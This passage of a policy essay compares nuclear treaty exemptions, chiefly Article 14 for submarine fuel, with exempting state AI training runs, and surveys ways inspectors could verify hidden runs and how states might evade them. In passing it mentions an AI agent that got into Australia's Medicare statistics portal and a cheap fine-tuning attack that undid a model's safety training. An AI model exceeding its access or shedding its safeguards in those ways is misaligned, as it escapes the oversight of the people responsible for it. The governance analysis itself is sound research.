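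The exemption still had drawbacks. The five exempt states could build as many weapons as they liked, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads around 1970 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Nuclear material can also go missing from uninspected stocks. In December 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague that had probably come from Russia, where no international inspector had ever counted the military stocks.

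The purpose of approving AI training runs is different. A regulator reviews a run because the model might help someone build a biological weapon, be stolen, or act in ways its developers can't control. None of these dangers depends on who owns the data centre. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal would have been as much of a problem if a foreign ministry had been testing it. Exempt governments could also give inspectors a promise to check, because a ministry has as much reason as a company to promise not to lose control of its model.

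The figures used earlier to illustrate the two keys show the difference in scale. Suppose that developers worldwide plan 20 frontier runs a year, that one in a hundred is dangerous, and that two working keys miss 16% of the dangerous ones. The expected number that get through each year is:

20 × 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.032

That is one about every 31 years. Now suppose that five of the 20 are state-run and exempt, so that 95% of the dangerous ones among them go ahead:

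15 × 0.01 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0715

That is about one every 14 years, and the exempt quarter of the runs accounts for two-thirds of the expected total. The inputs are invented, but any figures in which exempt runs escape most scrutiny give a similar pattern. In the nuclear case, if what matters is the number of countries with the bomb, the five exempt states add to it only through leaks.

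Governments have usually recognised this difference in other nuclear treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's preamble refers to a 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Fallout harms people whoever sets off the bomb, and the ban made no exception for countries that already had weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were the first to join, although France and China stayed out. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments agreed on a convention requiring early notice of reactor accidents that could affect other countries, and in 1994 they agreed on another about the safety of civil nuclear power stations. Both apply to nuclear-weapon states, although the 1994 convention excludes military reactors and relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

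### The case for copying the exception

The nuclear comparison holds up better, however, for AI risks that come from the spread of models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, examines open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on ordinary hardware without supervision. He cites an experiment in which ten purpose-written training examples undermined a commercial model's safety training at a cost of less than $0.20. Someone mainly worried about that kind of misuse has less reason to fear a ministry that keeps its model on an isolated network than a company that publishes its model's weights.

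Exempt governments could also take on duties like those in Articles I and III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by promising not to give their models to others or sell advanced chips to countries without a licensing system. But a promise not to pass on a model is harder to check than a promise not to pass on plutonium. Nuclear safeguards depend on detecting missing material, and an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be there.

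Exempting whole countries would also put most of the world's AI computing power beyond inspection. Gomes quotes Epoch AI figures that give the United States about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. If a treaty exempted those two as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts its five nuclear-weapon states, about a tenth would remain open to inspection. In 1968 there was plenty to inspect in the countries that renounced nuclear weapons, such as West Germany, Japan, Italy and Sweden, but inspectors under an AI treaty on the same pattern would mostly visit countries that don't train frontier models. Exempting only state-run projects would remove much less from inspection at first, but it would give the two governments a reason to bring more of their companies' work under state direction.

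The better argument for the exception is that the treaty might not have existed without it. The treaty could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it, so any of them could have blocked it. A more equal plan had already failed, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the later treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

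The ban on all nuclear tests supports the same argument. It has no exception for the five nuclear-weapon states, which all signed it in September 1996. By the end of 2025, 178 countries had ratified it, according to Hiroshima Prefecture. But it can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those have not, including the United States, Russia and China. It is still not in force after thirty years, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which treats the five differently from other countries, came into force in under two. The test ban has still had some effect, since only North Korea has carried out a nuclear test explosion this century.

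This is a good reason to expect an exception for state-run AI projects, and perhaps to accept one if the alternative is no treaty. But Hatz notes that schemes run by a club of advanced countries risk the same division into two classes that critics see in the nuclear treaty. Countries outside the club would also want to know what they would get. In 1968 the non-nuclear states gained access to civil nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb. Under an AI treaty with a similar exception, such an assurance might mean little, because their neighbours might never have planned a frontier run, and the runs that worried them would continue abroad without any outside check.

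Defining who is exempt would also be hard. Judging by the public record, a test based on past state-run projects would exempt nobody. A future cut-off date would encourage governments to finish a large training run before it. A past date would invite unverifiable claims about classified runs, because a training run, unlike a nuclear test, leaves no fallout to detect.

The 1963 test ban suggests that equal treatment is easiest when outsiders can check compliance without entering secret sites. It came into force about two months after the three governments signed it, and each could detect the others' atmospheric tests by sampling the air. They left out underground tests, largely because the United States wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than the Soviet Union would allow. A training run in a ministry's data centre presents the same difficulty as those underground tests, since foreign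 governments can find the site but can't tell from a distance what is happening inside.

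## Nuclear submarine fuel and the pause in inspections under Article 14

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states have a much narrower exemption than the five nuclear-weapon states. They promised not to build nuclear weapons, but a submarine reactor isn't a weapon, so an Article 14 arrangement can suspend normal inspection of its fuel while the submarine is using it. Drafters of a dual-key treaty could learn more from this exemption than from the five states' exemption, because it comes with conditions. But no country has completed an Article 14 arrangement, and Australia, Brazil and South Korea are still negotiating theirs.

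### Why submarine fuel is hard to inspect

A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can stay under water for months. The American and British navies use weapons-grade uranium, which contains more than 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. This fuel holds so much energy in a small reactor that an American Virginia-class submarine needs no refueling during its service life of about 33 years. France uses low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235, but must refuel its submarines about every ten years.

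The IAEA counts nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount a country would need for one simple nuclear weapon. According to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), the agency's first glossary set the figure at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235). For low-enriched uranium it is 75 kg, because a country would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb.

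Navies keep the amount of fuel in each reactor secret. Independent analysts commonly estimate about 500 kg of highly enriched uranium for a Virginia-class boat. At 93% enrichment, that gives:

500 × 0.93 = 465 kg of uranium-235

465 ÷ 25 ≈ 19 significant quantities

Eight such boats, the number Australia plans to have, would hold enough fuel for about 150 weapons. The estimate may be well off, and Australia's later boats will have a British-designed reactor, but even 200 kg in one boat would be enough for seven weapons.

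At a power station, inspectors count the fuel assemblies, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of weapons-usable material within one month if it is fresh and three months if it has been in a reactor. Inspectors can't work like this on a submarine, because the fuel is inside a welded reactor and the boat's location is secret. The reactor's design is also secret because it affects the boat's speed and noise.

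The difficulty comes from the submarine's military use, not from its reactor. West Germany and Japan both built nuclear-powered merchant ships, the *Otto Hahn* and the *Mutsu*, and their fuel came under ordinary safeguards because the ships were civilian.

It is also hard to remove uranium from a welded reactor. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023), Australia will receive its fuel inside complete power units and has told the agency that it will not enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make reactor fuel for the programme. To get the uranium, Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut it open and separate the uranium from intensely radioactive fuel in a chemical plant that it doesn't have. A country that makes its own fuel could take uranium more easily, because it handles the material before anyone welds it into a reactor.

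### Paragraph 14, clause by clause

The rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors asked the director general to use it as the basis for safeguards agreements with the non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty. Article 14 of Australia's agreement is its version of paragraph 14 of that document.

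Article 14 applies when a state "intends to exercise its discretion" to use safeguarded material in a permitted military activity. The state therefore makes the choice and doesn't have to show that it needs nuclear submarines or that diesel ones would be inadequate.

Under clause (a), the state must inform the IAEA of the activity and make two things clear. The first is that the military use doesn't break an earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. Suppliers often demand such promises, so this condition can be very important. South Korea's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States covers only civil uses, and South Korea's vice foreign minister said in June that the submarine fuel would need a separate agreement, as Davenport (2026) reports in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*. The second is that the state will not use the material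 for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while safeguards are off. The treaty already forbids that, so the pledge adds little in law, but it ties the promise to a particular stock of uranium.

Clause (b) requires an arrangement between the state and the agency. Under the IAEA's model text, safeguards stop "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity" and apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The arrangement must identify the period or circumstances of the pause, but only "to the extent possible", and the model sets no maximum, so a pause of 33 years would be compatible with the wording. During the pause, the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.

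The running total lets the IAEA compare the fuel that comes back with the fuel that went in, but the comparison is complicated because a reactor consumes uranium-235 as it runs. If the navy's secrecy left inspectors uncertain by ten percentage points about how much of a 465 kg core the reactor had consumed, they could not account for about 46 kg, nearly two significant quantities. Inspectors could avoid much of this problem if they could confirm that a welded unit had come back unopened.

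Clause (c) requires the IAEA's agreement to each arrangement but limits what that agreement can cover. The agency must give it "as promptly as possible", and it covers only timing, procedures, reporting and similar matters. It may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", or relate to how the navy uses the material. The IAEA can therefore hold out for better procedures, but it can't refuse because it opposes the submarines or demand reactor drawings in return for its agreement.

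Under other parts of the model agreement, either side can take most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decisions are binding, so the agency might lose if it held out unreasonably in the talks. But the Board can demand urgent action from the state even while a dispute is pending. If the Board finds that the agency can't verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, and the state can't take that finding to arbitration.

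A state could object that this last power covers only material "required to be safeguarded", and that submarine fuel has left that category. The wording favours the Board, because paragraph 14 itself uses that phrase for the material that a state may move to permitted military use, but no case has tested the point.

### Canada and Brazil

Italy and the Netherlands were likely users of Paragraph 14 from the start, since both were interested in nuclear-powered warships when governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s.

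Canada later came closest to using the exemption. In June 1987 its government announced it would buy ten to twelve nuclear-powered attack submarines, partly to patrol under the Arctic ice, and considered British and French designs. Arms control specialists raised much the same worry about precedent as they do now. The government cancelled the purchase in its April 1989 budget because of the cost, before choosing a design. Canada therefore left no completed arrangement for others to copy, and the IAEA never had to decide what it would accept.

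Brazil has worked on nuclear propulsion since the late 1970s. Its navy enriches uranium and is building a prototype reactor on land before the first submarine. Brazil's safeguards rest on a 1991 agreement with Argentina, the two countries' joint inspection agency and the IAEA. Article 13 of that agreement names submarines and provides for "special procedures" while the material is in use for propulsion, whereas the IAEA's model agreement refers to not applying safeguards. The IAEA lists two naval propulsion reports on Brazil, from May 2023 and November 2024, and talks were still going on in November 2026.

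An arrangement for Brazil would be harder to check than one for Australia. Brazil would enrich the uranium, make the fuel and operate the submarine itself, so inspectors would have to follow the material through several plants where it is accessible. Brazil also has no additional protocol, which would give inspectors wider access.

### Australia's negotiations

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership through which Australia is to get conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Australia will buy American boats from the early 2030s and later build its own with British help. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, formally asked the IAEA to start Article 14 negotiations in March 2023, after eleven technical meetings between the agency and the three governments.

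Australia also sent the IAEA early design information for the new facilities. In May 2023 inspectors visited the planned construction site to check that information, as well as the naval base that will maintain the boats. They have since taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. All this happened years before any submarine fuel was due in Australia, so the agency has a good picture of the country before the exemption began.

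The hardest terms were still open in late 2024. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the two sides were discussing how long the arrangement would last, in what circumstances it would apply, when safeguards would return, and what inspectors could verify before the fuel entered it. Those questions cover most of what clause (b) leaves to negotiation.

Progress since then has been slow. Australia and the IAEA held more talks in Australia in March 2026, and in June the Australian delegate told the Board that consultations "remain ongoing", according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). On 10 September, Britain's ambassador still spoke of an arrangement that Australia and the agency had yet to agree. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* confirms that no country had concluded one by the November Board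 meeting, which was 44 months after Wong's request.

### South Korea

South Korea's programme has moved faster. The United States approved it in a joint fact sheet in November 2025, and in May 2026 the defence ministry published a plan for submarines fuelled by low-enriched uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines* (2026) adds that the fuel should last a long time and that the first boat should enter service after the late 2030s.

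Rauf (2026) pointed out in February that South Korea had to report its early plans to the IAEA, and that there was no sign it had done so. Financial News' *Submission of IAEA CSA Intent Letter Marks 'First Step'* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had said by 7 September that Seoul had submitted the relevant declarations and formally notified the agency that it wanted Article 14 consultations. The first technical meeting took place on 8 October. In its first report on the programme, circulated in November, the IAEA found that South Korea had met its reporting obligations. Technical talks are to continue throughout 2027.

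South Korea intends to import uranium enriched to no more than 20% and make the fuel itself. That fuel couldn't be put straight into a bomb, but it is closer to weapons grade than the percentage suggests, because producing 20% uranium takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade from natural uranium. Davenport also points out that a country able to enrich its own submarine fuel could use the same technology to make weapons-grade uranium. South Korea doesn't plan to enrich uranium for the submarines, but the United States has agreed to support a process that would lead to civil enrichment there, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025).

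For now, South Korea's need for foreign fuel gives outsiders more power over it than Article 14 does. A senior official in Seoul told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide the material if consultations with the IAEA went badly. A supplier can refuse for any reason, including those that clause (c) bars the agency from using. Brazil enriches its own uranium, so it is not under that pressure.

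### The dispute over the word "loophole"

Critics often call Article 14 a loophole. In 2021 James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that AUKUS would set a damaging precedent. He worried that another country could declare a submarine programme, take highly enriched uranium out of safeguards for it, and use the uranium for weapons before inspectors noticed. He had little fear that Australia itself would build a bomb. Until AUKUS, any country that tried this would have been the first to use the exemption and would have drawn immediate suspicion, but afterwards it could cite Australia.

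Iran is a real example of this worry. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that Iran's government now says it needs its enriched uranium, including the 60% stock, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station but have not had access to Iran's other nuclear facilities since the attacks.

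Iran's case only partly supports Acton's argument. In 2018, three years before AUKUS, Iran told the IAEA of plans for naval reactors, so it didn't need Australia's example. It also has no Article 14 arrangement, so saying that its uranium is for submarines doesn't remove the stock from safeguards. But if Iran asked for an arrangement, the agency would have to negotiate, and clause (c) would bar it from refusing on the grounds that it doubted Iran wanted submarines.

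The AUKUS governments reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and provided for it. They also argue that the treaty allows transfers of nuclear material "at any enrichment level" if the countries involved meet their safeguards obligations (Australian Embassy in Vienna, *Agenda item 7*, 2026). Both points are legally sound, and the first is a good reason to avoid the word "loophole", which suggests a drafting mistake. But a deliberate exemption can still be dangerous, and the drafters wrote this one without a working example of how a country would account for fuel in a warship.

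Mayhew, a safeguards specialist writing for the European Leadership Network in 2023, thought critics exaggerated how new the AUKUS transfer was. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had for decades supplied highly enriched uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states for research reactors. The comparison works for the transfer itself but not for how the uranium is used afterwards, because a research reactor is a civil facility that inspectors can enter.

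The AUKUS governments told the IAEA Board in 2024 that Australia's arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight" (*Australias naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors*, 2024). They said the agency will still be able to meet its normal technical objectives for the country, which are to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear work.

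When Article 14 suspends the usual safeguards, other checks can replace them. Australia has offered "additional verification measures" and is discussing voluntary transparency with the agency. In April 2026 Grossi called it "indispensable" that inspectors could check that South Korea's material was only powering a submarine, The Korea Times reported. That goes further than clause (c), under which the agency's agreement may not relate to how the navy uses the material. A strong arrangement will therefore depend partly on what the country volunteers. Australia has good reason to offer more than the minimum because it wants to show that the exemption is safe, but a country with something to hide could accept only the minimum.

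### Who should set the terms

China, whose navy is one of those the AUKUS submarines are meant to deter, has objected at the Board since 2021 and wants governments to settle the terms collectively. Opponents of AUKUS have asked for a special committee of the Board to write a model arrangement, or for a group of experts open to all member states. At the Board meeting on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador made the same argument about South Korea, saying that the Board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors the fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

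The United States answered that the agency already has authority to negotiate such arrangements. The AUKUS partners add that governments have always settled their safeguards with the IAEA directly and in confidence, and that interference would politicise technical work. In the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(d)*, they also reject a "one size fits all" model because naval programmes differ. Mayhew agreed on both points, noting that Brazil and Australia have very different nuclear industries and that the Board's last special committee on safeguards, which met from 2005 to 2007, didn't agree on any recommendations.

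China's motives are plainly strategic, and a special committee would probably work for years without result. But China's argument has some force, because the first arrangement will affect every country whose neighbour later makes a similar one. Those countries can learn little from the published record. InDepthNews' *IAEA safeguards the continuing challenge of nuclear submarines* criticises the agency's first AUKUS report, from 2022, for covering mostly procedure and leaving out the critical technical questions. The 2024 report names several of these questions but doesn't give either side's position on them.

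Grossi has promised to send Australia's and South Korea's finished arrangements to the Board "for appropriate action". Nobody has defined that phrase. The Board could approve an arrangement, take note of it, ask for changes, reject it, or discuss it and do nothing.

Existing practice supports two views of whether the Board must approve an Article 14 arrangement. The Board approves each comprehensive safeguards agreement before it takes effect, but the agency's staff settle the technical annexes without a vote. An Article 14 arrangement resembles an annex because it fills in an agreement that the Board has already approved. Its effect is closer to that of a new agreement, since it suspends inspections that the Board approved. In *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), the partners leaned towards the annex view. They argued that the Board had already authorised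 the director general to conclude agreements based on the model agreement, which provides for these arrangements. They also insisted that nobody would bypass the Board.

Whether the Board must approve an arrangement or simply take note of it matters because most Board decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. If it must approve, a majority of governments could block an arrangement that the agency's experts found sound, or pass a weak one for an ally. If it takes note, the experts' judgment is final, and other governments can object but not block the arrangement. Even a Board with the power to approve should arguably keep to clause (c) and judge the procedures, not whether Australia should have the submarines.

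If the Board rejected the arrangement, normal safeguards would apply to the fuel in Australia's submarines, but neither Australia nor its suppliers would let inspectors examine the reactors. Australia would have to renegotiate, go to arbitration or delay the boats. Mayhew expects the Board's handling of the first case to set the precedent, so if it only took note of Australia's arrangement, it would find it hard to demand a vote on Brazil's or South Korea's.

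### What limits the exemption

Article 14 is better designed than most defence exemptions in other fields. A ministry that relies on the EU AI Act's military clause doesn't have to tell anyone, and a nuclear-weapon state can take material out of its voluntary offer after giving notice. A country that uses Article 14 has to declare the activity, report the material, negotiate the terms and accept that inspections will resume. But each requirement depends on details that no completed arrangement has settled.

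| Limit | What the model agreement requires | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The state informs the IAEA and pledges not to make weapons with the material | Whether naval fuel factories and stores can also be exempt |
| Counted | The state reports the total quantity and composition of exempt material | How exact the figures can be when the reactor's contents are secret |
| Temporary | The pause lasts only while the material is in the military activity | Whether the pause can last for a submarine's whole life |
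| Reversible | Safeguards return when the material goes back to peaceful use | When that happens, and how inspectors check fuel from a secret reactor |
| Agreed | The IAEA must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting | What the Board can do with an arrangement it dislikes |

The uncertainty in the first row could do the most damage. If "such an activity" means only the reactor in the submarine, inspectors can follow the uranium through enrichment and fuel production until it goes on board. If it means the whole naval programme, a country could remove its enrichment plant from inspection by declaring that the plant serves the navy. The narrow reading is more convincing, because enrichment is the same process whether the customer is a navy or a power station. Brazil's case will have to settle this, since Australia plans no enrichment or fuel production.

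The return to safeguards is almost as uncertain. When a submarine is retired, its used fuel still contains a large amount of weapons-grade uranium. A navy could keep that fuel in military storage for decades and say that it had not yet returned to peaceful use. An arrangement could prevent this by requiring safeguards to resume when the fuel leaves the reactor. Australia has agreed to manage the radioactive waste from its own submarines, so it will eventually face this question, but probably not before the 2050s.

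## Checking a classified training run without seeing its contents

Inspectors can weigh a submarine's nuclear fuel before it goes on board and examine it when it comes back. A training run leaves only a large electricity bill and a file that its owner can copy or hide. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. If a state agreed that a classified run required an international body's key, that body would need other evidence, and the ministry responsible for the run would suspect the body's inspectors of spying.

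How much a check exposes depends on whether the outside body wants to know if a run is happening, how large it is, or whether the model is safe. Foreign governments can usually see that a large data centre exists, so confirming a run reveals little. Measuring the run's size requires the number of chips, the hours they ran and some evidence of what they were doing, which would show rivals how much computing power the armed forces have. To judge safety, somebody has to question the model, and its answers may reveal what the ministry wants it for and which secret reports it was trained on.

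Fears of this kind have blocked inspections before. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site visits delayed arms control for years, and that the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

### The size of the ministry's run

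Each of the imaginary ministry's 100,000 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a real run might reach 35% of that peak. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

At that rate the ministry passes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations after 33 days. None of these figures comes from the model, so an inspector who knows how many chips were used and how long they ran can estimate the size of the run without reading any code.

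Now suppose the ministry lets inspectors watch 95% of its chips and hides the other 5,000. In 90 days the hidden chips perform:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

They would need about 22 months to reach 10²⁶. By then inspectors would have had many more chances to find them, and the model would probably be out of date.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) set a stricter standard in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. They assume that states run the projects and may spend billions of dollars on evading the rules, and they want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A run on a hidden 5% of the chips would take only 20 times as long, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99,000 of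 the ministry's 100,000 chips.

The 22-month estimate also depends on its assumptions. If the hidden chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, the run would take 15 months. Without that change, chips five times as fast as the H100 would need a little over four months. Many chips also run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a treaty would have to specify whether operations on both count the same.

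The threshold matters more than any of these. The 5,000 hidden chips would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 66 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the chips would reach in less than a week.

The most doubtful assumption is that the hidden run trains a model from scratch. If the ministry already has an approved model, it can use the hidden chips to train that model further. The military version in the earlier example took an extra 10²⁴ operations, so 5,000 chips could produce it in that same week.

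### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long most of the main methods would take to develop if governments wanted them.

| Method | What it can establish | What the ministry gives away | Estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | That a large data centre exists | Nothing it could easily hide | Already in use |
| Chip register with physical checks | How many chips there are, and where | Its computing capacity | Under 1 year |
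| Slow links between groups of chips | That those chips can't join a large run | The layout of its network | Under 1 year |
| Recorded power signatures | That chips are doing work an inspector has already seen | Its code, during the recording | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of the work | That the declared run took place | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring hardware | What the chips are doing | Very little, if the hardware is sound | 2–5 years |

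The methods that would protect secrets best are the least ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, three using technology and three relying on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

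The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology, but they are hardest to use in a classified project, where staff are vetted for loyalty and commit a crime if they talk to foreigners. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers, which would help someone who had already decided to leave the country.

### Counting the chips

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors then visit the declared data centres and look for a random sample of the chips on the list. If 5,000 of the ministry's 100,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

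1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

So a visit of an hour or two could reveal a fairly small diversion, provided the ministry had registered the chips. Chips that never entered the register are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is 200 times as many as the ministry needs to hide. New chips are easier to track, because only a few factories make them.

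If the ministry moved its 5,000 chips to a secret building, they would draw about 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the satellite-image classifier behind that threshold missed all four data centres below 10 megawatts in its sample. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that on a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government works to conceal it. Researchers have also considered the seabed as a hiding place, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it unclear whether anyone could train a frontier model there.

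Armed forces have let foreign inspectors count nuclear warheads, which they guard more closely than chips. Under New START, in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 until February 2026, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its nose section with the contents covered. The inspectors counted the covered shapes without learning what a warhead looked like. If the host said one of the objects wasn't nuclear, they could check this with a neutron detector.

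The ministry could do something similar by covering the labels and cables in its server cabinets and letting inspectors open a few cabinets of their choice. But such visits can easily stop. Both sides suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

### Inside a military site

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than New START, because any member can ask for an inspection of any site in another member's territory. It does not exempt armed forces. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, including military sites, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97.

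Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can request a challenge inspection at short notice. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can negotiate managed access, which limits the inspection to protect unrelated secrets. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed substance. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way.

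The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right, so the law restores for one country the defence exemption that the negotiators had left out. Under the convention, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection. No president has had to use the 1998 power against one, because no member had requested one by 2025. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An international AI body would have the same problem if it could inspect a ministry only after another government had made a public accusation.

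Managed access is also harder to apply in a data centre than at a chemical plant. At a chemical plant, the host can switch off the computer screens and inspectors can still take samples from the pipes, but in a data centre the computers are what the inspectors came to examine. Managed access would protect the ministry's secrets while inspectors counted chips, followed cables and checked the shutdown controls, but not while they tried to find out what the chips were computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

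### Watching the power supply and the network

Every operation uses electricity, and a meter on the building's supply cable is harder for the ministry to falsify than its own software. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results and start again about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a recognisable rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

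The tests also covered eight ways of hiding a training run. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used the most effective method, and in small-scale tests that method needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much computation to get the same result. These are good results for such a cheap instrument, but the power data came from a mathematical model, not a working data centre. Other machinery with a similar cycle also sets off the detector.

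A power meter could therefore expose training at a site that the ministry described as a weather-forecasting centre, but it is much worse at measuring how much training took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the same three researchers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy each operation used on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, and found that it varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. An operator could run its declared work on little energy and use the electricity it saved for hidden work. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest conditions the researchers considered.

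As a rough guide, the ministry's chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if they never waited for data. A limit of 116% would allow about 9 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, far above the threshold. A limit of 5.9% would allow about 4.6 × 10²⁵ over the same period, which would still add up to 10²⁶ in six and a half months.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a finer check, which compares the current flowing into a single chip with recordings of work the operator has declared. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, because hidden training and harmless non-AI work get similar scores. Inspectors would then have to ask the ministry what the chip was doing, and the answer might be classified.

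Inspectors can also check the network between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips that aren't supposed to be training into groups of about 128, with slow links between the groups. Inspectors could verify the links from the cables and leave cameras behind, without seeing any code. This would suit chips that run the finished model for the tax office. But new training methods that need less communication could defeat this safeguard.

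Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre without letting the verifier read it. Their device turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the codes, and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier challenges a code, the operator must produce matching data inside a secure facility. The operator also gets a copy of the signal sent to the verifier, so it can confirm that the signal contains only the codes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

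This would protect the ministry's secrets well, but nobody has built the device yet. It would also catch hidden work only if the results left through the monitored cables. A ministry could train a second model and use it inside the same building, whereas a company has to send its model's answers to customers.

### Repeating part of the run

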